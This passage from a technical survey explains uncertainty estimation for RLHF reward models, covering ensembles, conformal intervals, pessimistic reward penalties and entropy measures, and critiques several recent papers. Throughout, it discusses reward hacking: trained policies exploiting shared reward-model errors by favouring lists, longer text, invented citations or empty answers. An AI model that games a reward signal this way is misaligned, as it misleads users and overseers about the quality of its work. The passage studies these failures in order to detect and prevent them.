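This basic recipe gives every response an interval of the same width, so the width can't help decide which scores to distrust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the width. Its reward model predicts a series of quantiles, the values that the rating should fall below 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. The held-out responses then determine how many of the bands between quantiles an interval has to include. The resulting width mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An interval may be wide because the reward model lacks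 relevant data, or because people rate this kind of answer very differently.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If common prompts make up nine-tenths of the total, a 90% interval could cover the true rating 95% of the time on those prompts and only 45% of the time on the rest. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that holds for nearly every response, but only as the number of held-out responses grows without limit and the predicted quantiles become accurate.

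Reinforcement learning poses a bigger problem because it changes the responses. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out that each policy update can move the new responses further from the held-out ones, and that Pan and colleagues' procedure doesn't correct for this. Their own method trains a classifier at each step to estimate how much more common each kind of response has become. If a kind of response is now three times as common, each held-out response of that kind counts three times as much.

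This correction assumes that responses which look alike to the judge still have the same range of true quality. Reward hacking can break that assumption. For example, answers with detailed citations may have been good before training, but once the policy has learned that citations score well, it may invent them. Reweighting the old examples wouldn't reveal the change, because the citations in them were all real.

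### Twenty-five reward models

Ensembles remain the most common method, and the best evidence on their weaknesses comes from Google. In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble whose members started from the same language model and differed in the initial weights of their last layer. The combined predictions were well calibrated, but the members' disagreement was only weakly correlated with actual error. Using that disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.

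Eisenstein and colleagues could test that idea because they trained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

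On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant answers and 91.3% on factual consistency. The standard deviation across the 25 was at most 1.2 percentage points for every model size and task.

The differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 16 responses to a prompt and had each reward model pick the best. On Reddit summaries and assistant answers, two reward models built on different pretrained copies picked different responses more than half the time, at every model size. Reward models built on the same copy as the one that picked a response scored that response higher than reward models built on other copies did. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion, because reward models that share a pretrained copy are a poor check on each other's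 choices.

Reward models disagreed more as RLHF went on. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five Reddit summaries per prompt from the current policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower between reward models that didn't share a pretrained copy. Some of the decline may have occurred because training made the policy's summaries more alike, which would make them harder to rank even for accurate reward models.

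Ensembles of reward models did better than single models, and more diverse ensembles helped more. The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models built on different pretrained copies with ensembles built on the same copy. For Reddit summaries, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of many samples, then had an even larger reward model compare the picks with ordinary responses from the starting policy. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared pretrained copy and 90% for one with different copies. On factual consistency, the gains were small and the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally.

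RLHF moves the policy much further than picking the best sample does, and during RLHF the evaluator's score sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles built on different pretrained copies, where it happened only with the smallest models. But the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, revealed more reward hacking.

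### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs and found patterns that even the diverse ensembles had rewarded. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list format, with no real difference between preferred and rejected answers. After RLHF, the share was roughly 50%, both for policies trained against three of the individual ensemble members and for the policy trained against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Summaries from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the chance of numerical errors.

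The Reddit data did contain a slight preference for longer summaries, which training exaggerated. The lists are more worrying, because a developer checking how often the preferred answers contained lists would have seen nothing unusual.

The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls between answers that resemble the training data, but underestimate it for answers far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. For example, suppose the training answers run from 50 to 200 words and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points per 100 words. All five will then score an 800-word answer at least 5.4 points above a 200-word one, and predict that more than 99% of people would prefer it. If people actually lose patience after 300 words, all five are wrong, and the training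 data contains no answers long enough to correct them.

This also explains how agreement could fall during RLHF while every ensemble member rewarded the same flaw. Reward models can rank five long lists differently and still all score lists above other formats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a policy trained ideally on the average score of n reward models, drawn independently from the same training procedure. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn if trained on the procedure's average reward model, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore leads to the best possible policy if the average reward model is right, but to the policy that is best according to the bias if that model is biased.

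A simple case shows why. Let each reward model's score be the true reward r*, plus a bias b that all members share, plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The average of n scores has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r - r^*)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More members reduce the second term and leave the first alone. The disagreement between members estimates s, so it gives no information about b.

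Suppose answer A has a true value of 0 and answer B has a true value of 0.5, but all the reward models overrate A by 1 point, perhaps because it is a list. Each score also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, A scores half a point higher than B. A single reward model will rank A, the worse answer, first about 64% of the time. The average of 25 reward models will do so 96% of the time, and the average of 100 more than 99.9% of the time. Without the shared bias, the larger ensembles would rank B first just as often.

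The theorem describes what happens as an ensemble grows, but it is little help in choosing how many reward models to train, because its bound includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β. Here M is the largest score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When M is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no new experiments on ensembles, but their result fits what Eisenstein and colleagues saw.

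### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares the three shared-weight ensembles with the Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. Some models started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models, and others from versions of Qwen3 that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

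In the comparison, a method gains credit for confident predictions that are right and loses credit for confident ones that are wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores don't overlap. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs of answers and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, with 60 of the right predictions and eight of the wrong ones counting as confident. Making the intervals very wide would avoid the eight confident errors, but it would also lose the credit for the 60 confident correct predictions.

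The Bayesian last layer had the best score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small scoring networks on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The last layer and the ensemble both leave the language model frozen, and both did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also retrain the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As model size increased, confident successes increased faster than confident errors decreased.

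The four methods differed less in calibration. Their expected calibration error was mostly below 0.10, so a predicted preference of 80% was typically within about ten points of the real rate. The upper and lower bounds usually had errors below 0.04, but that measure only penalizes bounds that are too narrow, so a method that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

The comparison also depends on the interval widths the researchers chose. They multiplied the uncertainty by 2 for the small scoring networks and for dropout, and by 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer. They left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates without its complications. The results are a reasonable guide to choosing a method for sorting ordinary comparisons, but they don't show which method would detect a policy exploiting a shared mistake.

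### Why low uncertainty is weaker evidence

When the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may all be right or may share a mistake. Training tends to steer the policy toward shared mistakes, which disagreement can't reveal. The policy gains much more from a response that all the models overrate than from one that a single model overrates, because in the second case the other models' scores lower the average.

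In an invented example, an ensemble scores 1,000 responses before training and badly overrates 100 of them. Its members disagree strongly on 60 of those 100, and on 90 of the 900 that it scores properly. After training, it badly overrates 400 of 1,000 new responses, mostly because its members make the same mistakes.

| | Strong disagreement | Little disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 150 overrated (40%) | 40 of 850 overrated (5%) |
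| After training | 60 of 120 overrated (50%) | 340 of 880 overrated (39%) |

Responses on which the reward models strongly disagree are worth checking in both cases. But a developer who had learned before training that low disagreement meant a 5% risk would now be wrong by a factor of eight. They could discover this only by checking some of the responses on which every reward model agrees.

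## What should training do when the policy is confident and the reward model is unsure?

Training should lower the reward for responses whose scores are uncertain, preferably before the policy has settled on one of them. If the reduction is too small, the policy keeps learning to exploit the reward model's errors, but if it is too large, the policy can become confident in the worse of two answers.

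### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose a policy generates 100 equally good responses to a prompt. The reward model scores 90 of them with a typical error of 0.2 points. The other ten are of a kind that was rare in its training data, and its typical error on those is 2 points. The errors average zero in both groups, but one of the ten still gets the highest score about 99% of the time, and that score is about three points too high on average.

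When the reward model overrates a response, training pushes the policy towards it, and the policy becomes confident because of the error. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.1, overrating a response by three points multiplies its odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

That confidence also makes the mistake harder to undo. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward, so a reward penalty has an effect only if it differs between responses in the group. Suppose a policy writes answer A with a probability of about 0.99995 and answer B otherwise. With eight responses per group, only about one group in 2,750 will contain a B. In the others, every response gets the same penalty, and subtracting the average cancels it. The reward penalty therefore does almost nothing, though the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards its starting model.

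### The same problem in critics

Researchers had this problem with critics before RLHF was common. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) studied simulated robots whose policy learns to choose the actions a critic values most. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 11, so the higher estimate averages 10.5.

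Critics also learn from their own predictions, because the target for each step is the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next step. If a half-point overestimate entered at every step, and each step into the future counted 1% less than the one before, the estimates would eventually be about 50 points too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this overestimation bias also arises when a policy improves by small gradient steps, given some basic assumptions. They also found that a standard method's estimates were clearly higher than the returns its policy earned on two simulated movement tasks. Overestimation can create a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the policy takes it more often, and the next update reinforces it.

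An established remedy, which uses a slightly older copy of the critic as a check, helped little because the policy changed so slowly that the two copies made nearly the same mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two critics and used the lower of their two estimates as the learning target. In the example above, if two independent critics each value an action at 9 or 11, the lower estimate averages 9.5. Fujimoto's team considered an underestimate much less harmful than an overestimate, because a policy avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error. Taking the minimum also steers the policy towards actions with more certain values, since the expected minimum falls as the estimates become noisier. Their algorithm, TD3, beat the existing methods on all seven tasks they tried.

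*WD3* (2020) later reported that taking the minimum makes TD3 underestimate values, which harms its performance. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) also treats the underestimation as an error to correct.

A reward model isn't trained on its own predictions, so its errors don't compound from step to step. But if the reward model is frozen, its errors aren't corrected either, and it gives the thousandth copy of a bad answer the same inflated score as the first. With a critic, training can correct the estimate using the rewards that follow an action.

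### Three ways to combine scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining several reward models' scores into one reward. The table applies them to the earlier pair of responses. Each response's five scores average 1.1, but one response's scores are close together and the other's range from −0.6 to 2.6.

| Rule | Reward | Scores close together | Scores far apart |
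|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Worst case | lowest score | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Variance penalty, with λ = 0.5 | average − λ × variance | 1.09 | 0.34 |

The mean isn't pessimistic. If one of the five models overrates a response by 10 points, the average rises by 2 and the policy can still exploit the error. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. However, a single model that underrates a good answer can determine that answer's score, and Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can reduce performance. The variance penalty uses all the scores, but someone has to choose λ.

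### One formula for all three

Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from a single formula. They start with a distribution p of plausible rewards for a response, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary opponent then shifts probability towards the low rewards to make the response look bad. The opponent pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the altered distribution Q and the original, so the effective reward is

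$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescaling. Substituting that distribution back in gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If the plausible rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/2β²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

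$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with λ set to 1/(2β). A very large β keeps the opponent from changing anything, so the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can make changes with almost no penalty, and the formula gives the lowest score. For the response with widely spread scores, the effective reward is 1.02 when β is 10, 0.45 when β is 1, and −0.44 when β is 0.1.

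The Gaussian version can give a much lower reward than the formula it simplifies. With β at 0.1, it gives that response an effective reward of −8.35, even though the lowest of the five scores is −0.6 and no weighted average of them could be lower than that. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is biased when there are few scores and sensitive to a single low score.

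They ran no experiments, and the formula doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a reward. A similar derivation without the opponent gives +β log E[e^(r/β)], which raises the reward of an uncertain response. Pessimism is a choice, made because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

### How doubt changes the policy

In the earlier example, the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, A scores one point higher, and β is 0.1. Now suppose the reward model is sure of B's score but not of A's, and the developer subtracts σ²/2β from A's reward.

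| σ for A | Penalty | A's remaining lead | Probability that the policy writes A | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | −0.80 | 0.0003 | 0.95 |

At a σ of 0.4, the penalty makes the policy less sure of A, as one might hope. But at 0.5 the policy writes B 92% of the time, and at 0.6 it writes B 99.97% of the time. By the reward model's own estimates, A is still 95% likely to be the better answer. The penalty has made the policy confident in B instead of unsure between the two answers, and the policy's low entropy would look the same if the reward model had been sure of B.

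The penalty is so harsh because β is used twice. In RLHF it sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model, and in the new formula it also sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for assuming low rewards. A developer who sets β low to let the policy move freely therefore also gets an extremely pessimistic reward. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both "for simplicity" and say that the two needn't be equal. If the opponent's coefficient were 1 while the policy's stayed at 0.1, the penalty at a σ of 0.6 would fall from 1.80 to 0.18, and the policy would write A 99.97% of the time.

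Measuring σ precisely enough for this formula is also hard, and with a small ensemble, chance error could flip the policy's choice. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of five gives a variance estimate with a relative error of about 71%. Suppose the true variance of A's score is 0.2, so the penalty exactly cancels A's lead and the policy should write each answer half the time. If the estimate is 71% too low, the policy writes A 99.9% of the time, and if it is 71% too high, the policy writes B just as often.

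The penalty only affects the policy if the uncertainty differs between answers to the same prompt. If A and B both had a σ of 0.5, each would lose 1.25 points and the policy would go back to writing A with probability 0.99995. That is the right result if the uncertainty comes from an offset that moves both scores together, but not if the two errors are independent, because the difference between the scores is then more uncertain than either score. A better penalty would depend on the uncertainty of the difference between a response's score and that of a reference answer.

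### What Coste and colleagues found

Coste and colleagues tested their three rules against a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model, which had seven billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses written by a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the same labels. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

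The first experiments used best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of N responses. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty overoptimized, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

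PPO was harder to protect from overoptimization. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss in performance. Without the pessimistic rules, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong (β = 0.2) to prevent it, and performance suffered considerably. This is probably the best practical argument for pessimism, because a discount for disagreement restrains the policy mostly where the reward model is unreliable, while a strong KL penalty restrains it everywhere.

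The researchers also tracked disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The penalty trained the policy to avoid responses on which the reward models disagreed, so low variance late in such a run is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

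In the run with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.1, far below the 50 that the later formula, 1/(2β), gives when β is 0.01. They found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Developers are probably better off tuning λ on held-out judgments than deriving it from β.

This was a favourable test for ensembles because randomly reversed labels don't consistently favour any kind of answer. Human raters, however, may consistently favour long or confident answers. No rule for combining scores can remove an error that every member of an ensemble shares. Eisenstein and colleagues found one such error, a tendency to score lists too highly. All the models were also small by today's standards.

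### One worst case for the whole policy

The variance penalty scores each response by its own worst plausible reward, so the assumptions behind different scores can contradict each other. Suppose a reward model is unsure how much people value formality, and its estimate for one unit of formality could be half a point too high or too low. Half the policy's answers are one unit more formal than a reference answer, and half are one unit less formal. The formal answers each lose half a point in case formality is overvalued, and the informal ones each lose half a point in case it is undervalued. But either error would help one half of the answers as much as it hurt the other, leaving the average unchanged.

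Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the contradiction by looking for the single reward function that makes the policy as a whole look worst. Their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), keeps the reward model's features fixed and considers every set of last-layer weights within a certain distance b of the fitted ones. The matrix M summarises the features seen in training, much as H does in the Bayesian last layer. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of a set of reference answers, the policy's average lead over the references loses

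$$b\,\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}$$

In the formality example, g is zero and so is the penalty. If all the policy's answers became more formal, the penalty would be the full half-point. The method also measures how far the policy's answers outscore acceptable ones, so an offset that raises every score cancels out.

The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models and judged the results with GPT-4 and human labelling. On summaries of Reddit posts, AdvPO won 75% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. On the Anthropic HH dialogue dataset, it won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied.

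Much of the gain on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. When PPO also received them, AdvPO's result fell to 55% wins and 39% losses. AdvPO also beat a version of PPO that penalised each response separately using the same uncertainty estimate, by 67% to 30% on summaries, but that version had no reference answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. None of their comparisons isolates the benefit of being less pessimistic, because each also changes the reference answers or the uncertainty estimate.

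In a separate test, they used a gold reward model to compare an ensemble's disagreement with the actual error in the score. With three 3-billion-parameter reward models, the correlation on summaries was negative, so a variance penalty would have tended to penalize larger errors less. Policies trained with that ensemble's penalty lost to policies trained with the last-layer estimate by 64% to 26%.

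### Weakening the update instead of the reward

A pessimistic developer can leave the score unchanged but reduce its influence on training. Pan and colleagues do this in uncertainty-aware reward modeling (UARM), published in June 2026. They address a problem with how GRPO calculates advantages. In one example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long answer full of bold type and buzzwords mistakenly scores 20. That raises the average of the four responses to 9. The bad answer then has an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely.

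UARM treats the width of each response's conformal interval as a measure of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the variance of the true rewards, σ²_signal. Each advantage then becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

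where μ is still the group's ordinary average. A response with a precise score keeps nearly all its influence, and one with a very uncertain score loses most of it.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the bad answer and 1 for the other three. The bad answer's advantage drops from +1.66 to about +0.40, a big improvement, but the good answer's goes from −0.15 to about −0.22. Its score of 8 is still below the average of 9, and the weighting can change the size of an advantage but not its sign. A natural fix would be to leave doubtful scores out of the average or give them less weight in it.

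Pan and colleagues tested how well the intervals identify reliable scores. For each method, they selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty, then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings the method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Deep ensemble | Strongest competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
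| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, well ahead of the ensembles but only slightly ahead of the strongest competitor. Pan and colleagues also say in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments only measure how well it predicts ratings. They leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

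### Dividing by the uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (UARD) divides an action's estimated value by a measure of doubt. It combines the disagreement σ_m between several critics with the disagreement σ_h between annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, the score for an action of average value μ is

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

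An action worth 4 points with a combined uncertainty of 3 therefore scores 1. The main experiments used small grids in which an agent tries to reach a goal worth 10 points while passing traps that give 4 points but are harmful. On a 10-by-10 grid, an ordinary agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average during the last 100 episodes, while the UARD agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. Conservative Q-learning, an older method that penalises unfamiliar actions, didn't help, with about 4,367 visits.

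The most useful result comes from removing parts of the method in a smaller version of the task. The ordinary agent averaged 16.2 trap visits. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without using them to discount values lowered the average only to 13.5. Discounting for the annotators' disagreement alone lowered it to 9, for the critics' disagreement alone to 4, and for both to close to zero.

The traps were unusually easy to detect, though, because the annotators were simulated and one of them gave highly variable ratings specifically to the traps. It's also unclear whether the agent learned the intended task. Its true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by wandering for all 40 permitted steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step, but its observed return was 9.1, which suggests it reached the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but they differ by 13.1.

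Division, unlike subtraction, also pulls negative values towards zero, so an action worth −4 with an uncertainty of 3 scores −1 and looks better than one that is certainly worth −2. The paper proves that greater uncertainty lowers the score only when the value is positive. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so the answer that ranks highest under this rule could depend on an arbitrary offset. A developer would have to fix a meaningful zero before using the division rule in RLHF.

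### Does a cautious start make hacking worse?

These experiments rarely measure both the policy's entropy and the reward model's uncertainty. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured both and concluded that caution can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version further on maths problems, with rewards from three smaller reward models, and compared the reward models' scores with the share of final answers that were correct.

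| β in the first stage | Hacking damage | Ensemble disagreement | Policy entropy before the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.81–0.82 |

The "pessimism" in the title means staying close to the starting model in the first stage. Training did not penalize the policy for uncertain scores, so the results are not evidence against the variance penalty.

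Sahoo and colleagues argue that a higher β makes the policy less varied, that a less varied policy causes more disagreement among the reward models, and that training then exploits the disagreement. The entropy figures don't support the first step. A difference in entropy of about 0.01 is a very weak explanation for damage that grew almost fivefold. Disagreement rose, but not in proportion to the damage. It rose by 0.23 between the first two settings, where damage increased by 12, and by 0.06 between the last two, where damage increased by 103.

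The theory has a similar problem. The paper's proposition is that entropy falls or stays level as β rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. Neither is true in general. In the A/B example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases entropy by moving the policy from near-certainty to 73%. If the starting model were already nearly certain of one answer, a higher β could lower entropy by keeping the policy closer to that model.

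The statistics can't support the conclusion either. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with p below 0.05, but they had only three runs. Three values can be ordered in six ways, and two of those give a perfect positive or negative correlation, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/3. The strength of the second-stage KL penalty also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

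The damage measure may be faulty. It divides the reward model's score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was close to zero. Any later correct answer would then produce an enormous negative number, and those steps would add nothing to the damage total, however much hacking took place. The paper interprets the negative differences as a sign that the reward model overestimates performance, but under its own definition they mean the opposite.

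The experiment is worth repeating with more settings, several runs of each, and a measure that doesn't divide by a number near zero. For now, it gives no good reason to think a low-entropy policy is more prone to reward hacking.

### Good answers that look unfamiliar

The best objection to pessimism is that the reward model may be unsure about an excellent answer because nobody has written one like it before. A reward model trained on ordinary proofs, for example, may have little basis for judging an elegant new one. If training penalizes that uncertainty, the policy learns to write conventional proofs. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can stop training from finding a good policy, and the UARD paper acknowledges that its discount may suppress useful exploration in areas such as scientific discovery.

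Yu, Wu and Block (2026) reply in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the problem is mainly penalising every unusual answer alike. Some methods do this by keeping the whole distribution of chosen answers close to what the model normally writes. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a separate penalty from each response's score, so an unusual answer can still rank first if its lead is larger than its penalty. In the A/B example, A ranks first until σ reaches about 0.45.

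Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so its squared error is used as the penalty. They tested the method by generating up to 512 responses per question with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and picking the one with the highest penalised score. The figures below are the percentage of picked answers that were correct when all 512 responses were available.

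| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the network was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions. But the last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model and picking the response with the most predictable features. This did best on two of the three tests, which weakens the reply to the objection. The experiment is good evidence that typical answers were safer than the ones this reward model scored highest, but it doesn't show that the method can identify good answers that look unusual.

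Another defence of pessimism is that wrongly discounting a good answer loses one possible improvement, while wrongly rewarding a bad one trains the policy to repeat it. Fujimoto and colleagues made much the same argument about critics, and it is a good reason to lean towards caution. But the loss can be permanent, because a policy stops producing answers that get little reward, and a frozen reward model's uncertainty about them won't fall. In a field where most of the value comes from a few original answers, losing them could do more harm than some reward hacking.

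The effect of the penalty also depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. If people disagree about a joke because their tastes differ, penalising the variance in their ratings steers the policy towards jokes that nobody minds. UARM's intervals include this aleatoric uncertainty, and UARD deliberately discounts for disagreement between annotators. Such a discount makes sense when disagreement is a sign of harm, but less so when it only reflects taste. For differences in taste, disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is a better basis for a discount, because it mainly reflects what the models haven't learned.

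A discount also doesn't reduce the reward model's uncertainty. If a stronger judge confirmed A's one-point lead and reduced σ from 0.5 to 0.2, the policy would write A 99.97% of the time under the same formula, instead of 8%.

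## What should training do when the reward model is confident and the policy is unsure?

Training should usually continue, because a policy that gives varied answers gives a reliable reward model something to compare. But the policy may also be unsure because the question has many good answers, and training shouldn't reduce that variety. The reward model may also be confidently wrong, in which case continuing trains the policy to repeat the mistake.

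### Three reasons for an unsure policy

The examples below are invented.

| Cause | What the policy does | Reward model's scores | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hasn't learned the task | Asked how many days lie between 3 March and 19 May, it answers 76, 77 or 78 | High for 77, low for the others | Agrees with the scores |
| Many answers are good | Asked to name a grey cat, it suggests Ash, Misty or Pewter | Nearly equal | Finds no real difference |
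| The reward model is wrong | Asked about a tenancy dispute, it gives either a plain, correct answer or one that cites an invented court case | High for the invented case | Reverses the ranking |

The scores alone identify the cat case, because they barely differ. The other two cases look the same during training, because in both the policy's answers vary and the reward model scores one of them clearly higher. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as an answer key, a stronger judge or a separate test of ability.

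*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reward model being wrong. In its experiment, Gemma-2B, a small language model, learned from the preferences of Beaver-7B, a reward model built for safety. The policy's responses averaged 206 characters at the start. By step 300, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and by step 500 all 16 were. Yet by Beaver's scores, the policy was now beating its starting version more than 70% of the time. Reading a few responses would have revealed the problem, but the reward model's score did not.

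### Wording, answers and strategies

A policy can appear unsure because of how its uncertainty is measured. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that token entropy can be high even when one token is far more likely than any other, if the remaining probability is spread over many tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 70% and a thousand others share the remaining 30% equally. The entropy is 2.68 nats, almost four times that of an even choice between two tokens, though the even choice is much harder to predict. The paper instead measures the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, which is about 0.7 in the first case and zero in the second.

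Semantic entropy also removes differences in wording. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, sample several responses to a maths problem and group them by final answer. If P(C) is the share of the sampled probability that falls in group C, then

$$H_{\text{meaning}} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

If eight equally likely responses all reach the answer 77 through different reasoning, their token entropy may be high, but their entropy over answers is zero. If four give 77, two give 76 and two give 78, the entropy over answers is 1.04 nats.

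Cao and colleagues use this measure to train on easy questions first, treating low entropy as a sign that a question is easy. But if a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the entropy is also zero, so the method would class that question as easy too. On open-ended questions, entropy can be high even when the policy has nothing to learn. Eight different cat names have an entropy of 2.08, twice that of the date question.

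*Not All Entropy Is Equal* therefore brings in the reward. It splits token entropy between solutions that pass a checker and solutions that fail:

$$H = p_{+}H_{+} + p_{-}H_{-}$$

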